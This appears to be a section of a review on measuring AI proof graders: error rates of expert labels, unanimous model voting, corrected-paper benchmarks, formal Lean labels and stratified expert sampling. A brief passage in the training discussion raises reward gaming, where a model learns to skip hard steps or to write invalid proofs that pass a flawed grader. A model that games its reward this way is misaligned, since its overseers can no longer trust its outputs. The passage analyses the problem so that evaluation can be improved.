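Even a 5% error rate among experts limits what their marks can show. Suppose a perfect grader reads 600 valid and 400 invalid proofs, and the experts misjudge 5% of each. The experts will mark 410 proofs invalid, but 30 of those are valid and the grader will accept them. Its false accept rate will appear to be 7.3%, although it has made no mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about model judges in general, that error rates estimated from human labels describe agreement with the annotator. Researchers can correct these rates in the same way as for an imperfect pipeline.

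Expert marks are good enough to expose a poor grader. Gonzalez and colleagues measured Llama 4 Maverick's false accept rate at 74.8%, which is consistent with the lower bound of about 70% calculated earlier from its pass rate. GPT-5.2 Pro, which they call their strongest evaluator, still accepted 38.0% of the proofs that the experts failed. Occasional expert mistakes cannot explain rates that high.

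Graders that are about as accurate as the experts are much harder to compare. On a test set from the Open Proof Corpus, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict 89.3% of the time, nearly as often as two judges agreed with each other. A better model could score only slightly higher before most of its apparent mistakes were errors in the labels.

Experts agree less often on finer scales. In Ma and colleagues' ProofBench dataset, five experts marked 435 solutions to 145 competition problems on a scale from 0 to 7. When more than one expert marked a solution, as happened for 41% of them, their marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts marked 48 olympiad solutions on the same scale. Their marks were within one point for 85% of the solutions but identical for only 58%. A one-point difference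 from an expert's mark is therefore weak evidence that a grader is wrong.

### Labels from unanimous models

Language models can label proofs far more cheaply than experts can. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected five verdicts on each proof, three from DeepSeek-R1 and one each from GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and kept a proof only if all five agreed.

They then divided the proofs into slices, each with a single problem source, type of prompt and model as author. People checked a sample from each slice in three rounds and had to agree with the models on at least 75%, then 80%, then 90% of the proofs checked so far. If a slice failed any round, the researchers discarded all of it.

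Only 18 of the 30 slices passed. Unanimous models were too unreliable in the other 12, and nobody would have known which ones without the audits. In the accepted slices, people agreed with the models on 94.3% of the checked proofs on average. This figure is somewhat inflated, because a slice needed a high score to be accepted. For a slice that only just passed, Yang and colleagues could say with 90% confidence only that the agreement rate was above 79.1%.

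The method produced 20,904 labelled proofs in under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours for marking them all by hand. Training on these labels raised a 32-billion-parameter grader's accuracy from 72.5% to 82.4% on a test set with human labels. Automatic labels other than formal ones can therefore also teach a model to agree better with people.

In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) give evidence about proofs on which the verdicts differ. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed model-written solutions to university textbook exercises eight times each, with access to a reference solution. Experts then marked 600 of these solutions without seeing Luna's reviews.

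| Reviews that found no error | Share of all solutions | Share of these that experts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

Fang and colleagues accept a solution only if all eight reviews pass it. Their reported "false acceptance rate" of 8.7% is the share of accepted solutions that experts rejected. The share of invalid solutions that were accepted works out to about 7%. The false reject rate is about 21%, and about half of the wrongly rejected solutions failed only one review. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found a similar trade-off among cheap judges. Requiring unanimity makes acceptances more reliable, while a majority vote accepts more of the valid proofs.

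Unanimous votes are a poor reference for measuring other graders, because they leave out the harder proofs and may contain the same mistakes the graders make. Yang and colleagues instead had two people label each of the 238 proofs in their own test set, including proofs on which the models had disagreed.

### Errors that authors corrected

Published corrections provide examples of real mistakes in research mathematics. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) built ArxivMathGradingBench by searching for papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had posted a new version with a comment about fixing a lemma, theorem or proposition. They checked the candidates by hand and kept 100 papers with 109 known errors.

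A grader reads the faulty version and lists where it finds errors. Barkallah and colleagues tried an ordinary model grader and their own method, which rewrites a proof as short, self-contained prose modules and checks each one. Both used GPT-5.4 mini, and both missed roughly 40% of the known errors, even with the findings of eight runs combined. Stronger models would probably miss fewer.

This benchmark can show that a grader missed an error, but not that an objection was unfounded, because the authors disclosed only the errors they knew about and an objection elsewhere in the paper may be correct. A grader that objected to every lemma would find nearly all the known errors. The labels also give only the location of each error, so a grader can get credit for objecting to the right lemma for the wrong reason. Somebody eventually noticed each of these errors, so they may be easier to find than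 errors nobody has noticed yet.

Barkallah and colleagues also obtained fuller labels from referee reports on AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. The referees explained what was wrong as well as where. Barkallah and colleagues started with 39 solutions, discarded those from one system that made many errors, and kept only the remaining solutions on which all the referees agreed. That left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, far too few correct proofs to measure a false reject rate.

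### Does a proof that can be formalized need a grader?

Brando Miranda, a doctoral student at Stanford University who works on AI for Lean, thinks that grading informal proofs is the wrong goal. The argument in Miranda's *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) is aimed at QEDBench and has four steps:

1. People want model graders because nobody can audit a long argument line by line, but a formal proof does not need such an audit.
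2. Only the theorem's statement needs a faithful translation. Once that exists, finding a formal proof is the easier part.
3. The kernel then checks the proof, and its verdict isn't another model's opinion.
4. A judge is needed only to decide whether the formal statement is the theorem that somebody meant.

An earlier post, *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026), similarly assigns the answer to the verifier and the question to a person.

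Miranda is largely right if the only question is whether a theorem is true, because a formal proof of a faithful statement settles that, whatever route the proof takes. Miranda also has good reason to trust the kernel over a panel of models, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that models' errors overlap.

QEDBench's problems come from graduate textbooks and qualifying exams, so their truth was hardly in doubt before any model attempted them, and the benchmark was not built to test it. A Lean proof of a theorem would be the same for all five models' answers, so it could not show which answers were sound. A teacher marking homework or a referee assessing a new method has the same difficulty, because step 2 does nothing to prevent silent repairs.

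Miranda's argument also covers only proofs that can be formalized. Gonzalez and colleagues chose expert marking partly because formalization would have cost too much to do at scale. That was a strong reason in 2025, when Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave correct informal proofs for almost 83% of a set of Putnam competition problems, while the best formal model they cite solved less than 19% of the full collection. That reason is much weaker now that AI agents have formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But more than half of OpenAI's October papers came without Lean code, and when a search for a formal proof fails, somebody still has to read the informal one.

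Graders are also useful where running Lean on every draft would be too slow or expensive. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used formal labels to train a small grader that reads only prose when in use. A grader like this could screen thousands of drafts and select the best to be formalized. Its users would need to know how often it is wrong on prose, but Miranda thinks researchers should stop measuring that.

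Miranda's proposed alternative, *VeriBench* (2026), has 884 tasks in which an AI agent translates a Python program into Lean and verifies it. It may be a good test of whether agents can write complete specifications for code, but it does not test how well they translate mathematicians' theorems. Miranda's list of projects also includes 1,000 human-graded solutions to Putnam problems, made to study partial credit.

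The strongest part of the argument is its call to measure how well judges recognize faithful statements. Formal labels also depend on that judgement, so progress on it would help researchers measure proof graders.

### Olympiads, training and research papers

Take the olympiad solution that states the last fact without proving it. The right response depends on the task.

| Task | Suitable response | Best main reference |
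|---|---|---|
| Marking an olympiad | 5 points out of 7 | Expert marks |
| Rewarding a model in training | No reward, so that the model does not learn to skip hard steps | Formal labels that follow the argument |
| Checking a research paper | Ask the author for a proof or a citation | Expert reports, with a formal proof of the main theorem if possible |

An olympiad mark depends on the marking scheme as well as the mathematics. When Ma and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 only the problem and the solution, its marks differed from the experts' by 1.68 points on average. When o3 also had a reference solution and the marking scheme, the difference fell to 0.96. A fair test of an olympiad grader therefore has to supply the same scheme that the experts used. Lean can settle whether a particular claim, such as an inequality, is true, but not how many points it is worth.

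Training needs far more verdicts than experts can provide. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used 32,000 proofs, counting repeats, in each of their main training runs for small graders. At 45 minutes per proof, experts would need 24,000 hours to mark 32,000 new proofs.

Errors in the reward also matter more when most attempts fail. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proofs, of which 100 are valid. With the error rates of the eight-review rule, about 79 valid proofs and 65 invalid ones would be rewarded, so 45% of the rewards would go to invalid proofs. That share would be 28% with the rough rates estimated earlier for LeanPRM's pipeline, which certified about 69% of valid proofs and 3% of invalid ones. The two sets of rates come from different proofs, so the comparison is only illustrative. Training could also raise either percentage by teaching the model to write the kinds of invalid proof that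 pass. If the model writes its proofs directly in Lean, nobody needs to translate the argument, but the reward then doesn't teach the model to write clear prose.

Two entries in ArxivMathGradingBench show why a research paper may need both formal labels and expert marks. In a paper on complex geometry, the author found an error in the proof of Lemma 5 that affected the main result and left it unclear whether that result was true. A formal proof or refutation of the main theorem would be very useful there. In a paper on dynamical systems, a reader found a mistake in the calculations for Lemma 4.1, which the author corrected without changing the main results. A referee who objected to Lemma 4.1 would have been right, but a formal proof of the main theorem could have compiled without revealing the mistake.

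### Combining the references

Researchers can combine the references by using formal labels where they exist and having experts mark a sample of the other proofs, chosen using model votes. Before anyone marks a proof, the experts and the pipeline's designers have to agree on how much justification a valid proof needs.

Suppose researchers want to know how often a grader misjudges a set of 1,000 proofs. The pipeline labels 600 of them, and the grader disagrees with 48 of those labels. Several models then vote on the 400 unlabelled proofs. They are unanimous on 280 and split on 120. The experts mark a random 60 from each group.

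| Vote on the unlabelled proofs | Proofs | Marked by experts | Grader's mistakes | Estimated mistakes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 280 | 60 | 6 (10%) | 28 |
| Split | 120 | 60 | 24 (40%) | 48 |

The grader misjudges an estimated 76 of the 400 unlabelled proofs (19%). Adding its 48 disagreements with the labels on the other proofs gives 124 mistakes in 1,000 (12.4%), before any correction for errors in the labels. The experts need about 90 hours, compared with 750 for marking everything.

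Fang and colleagues sampled this way. They aimed for equal numbers of solutions from the four groups in their table, recorded each solution's chance of selection and weighted the results accordingly. Their figures also show why experts should check the unanimous cases too. Out of every 100 solutions, the experts failed nearly 4 that had passed all eight reviews, which is more than all the bad solutions in the group with one dissenting review.

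Experts also have to check the translations behind the formal labels. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical computer science, experts with doctoral-level backgrounds compare each Lean version with the original theorem and with the results its proof depends on. The Lean proofs must compile without shortcuts that bypass the proof, and another expert reviews the finished version. This takes more work than checking only the theorem statement, but it can catch a formal proof that relies on the wrong intermediate results.

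Errors that authors have corrected in their own papers can serve as an additional test for graders of research papers. Researchers can report the share of these errors that the grader found and the average number of other objections it raised per paper, so that a grader can't score well just by objecting to everything. These results don't belong in the 12.4% estimate, because the test uses different papers and includes no proofs known to be valid.
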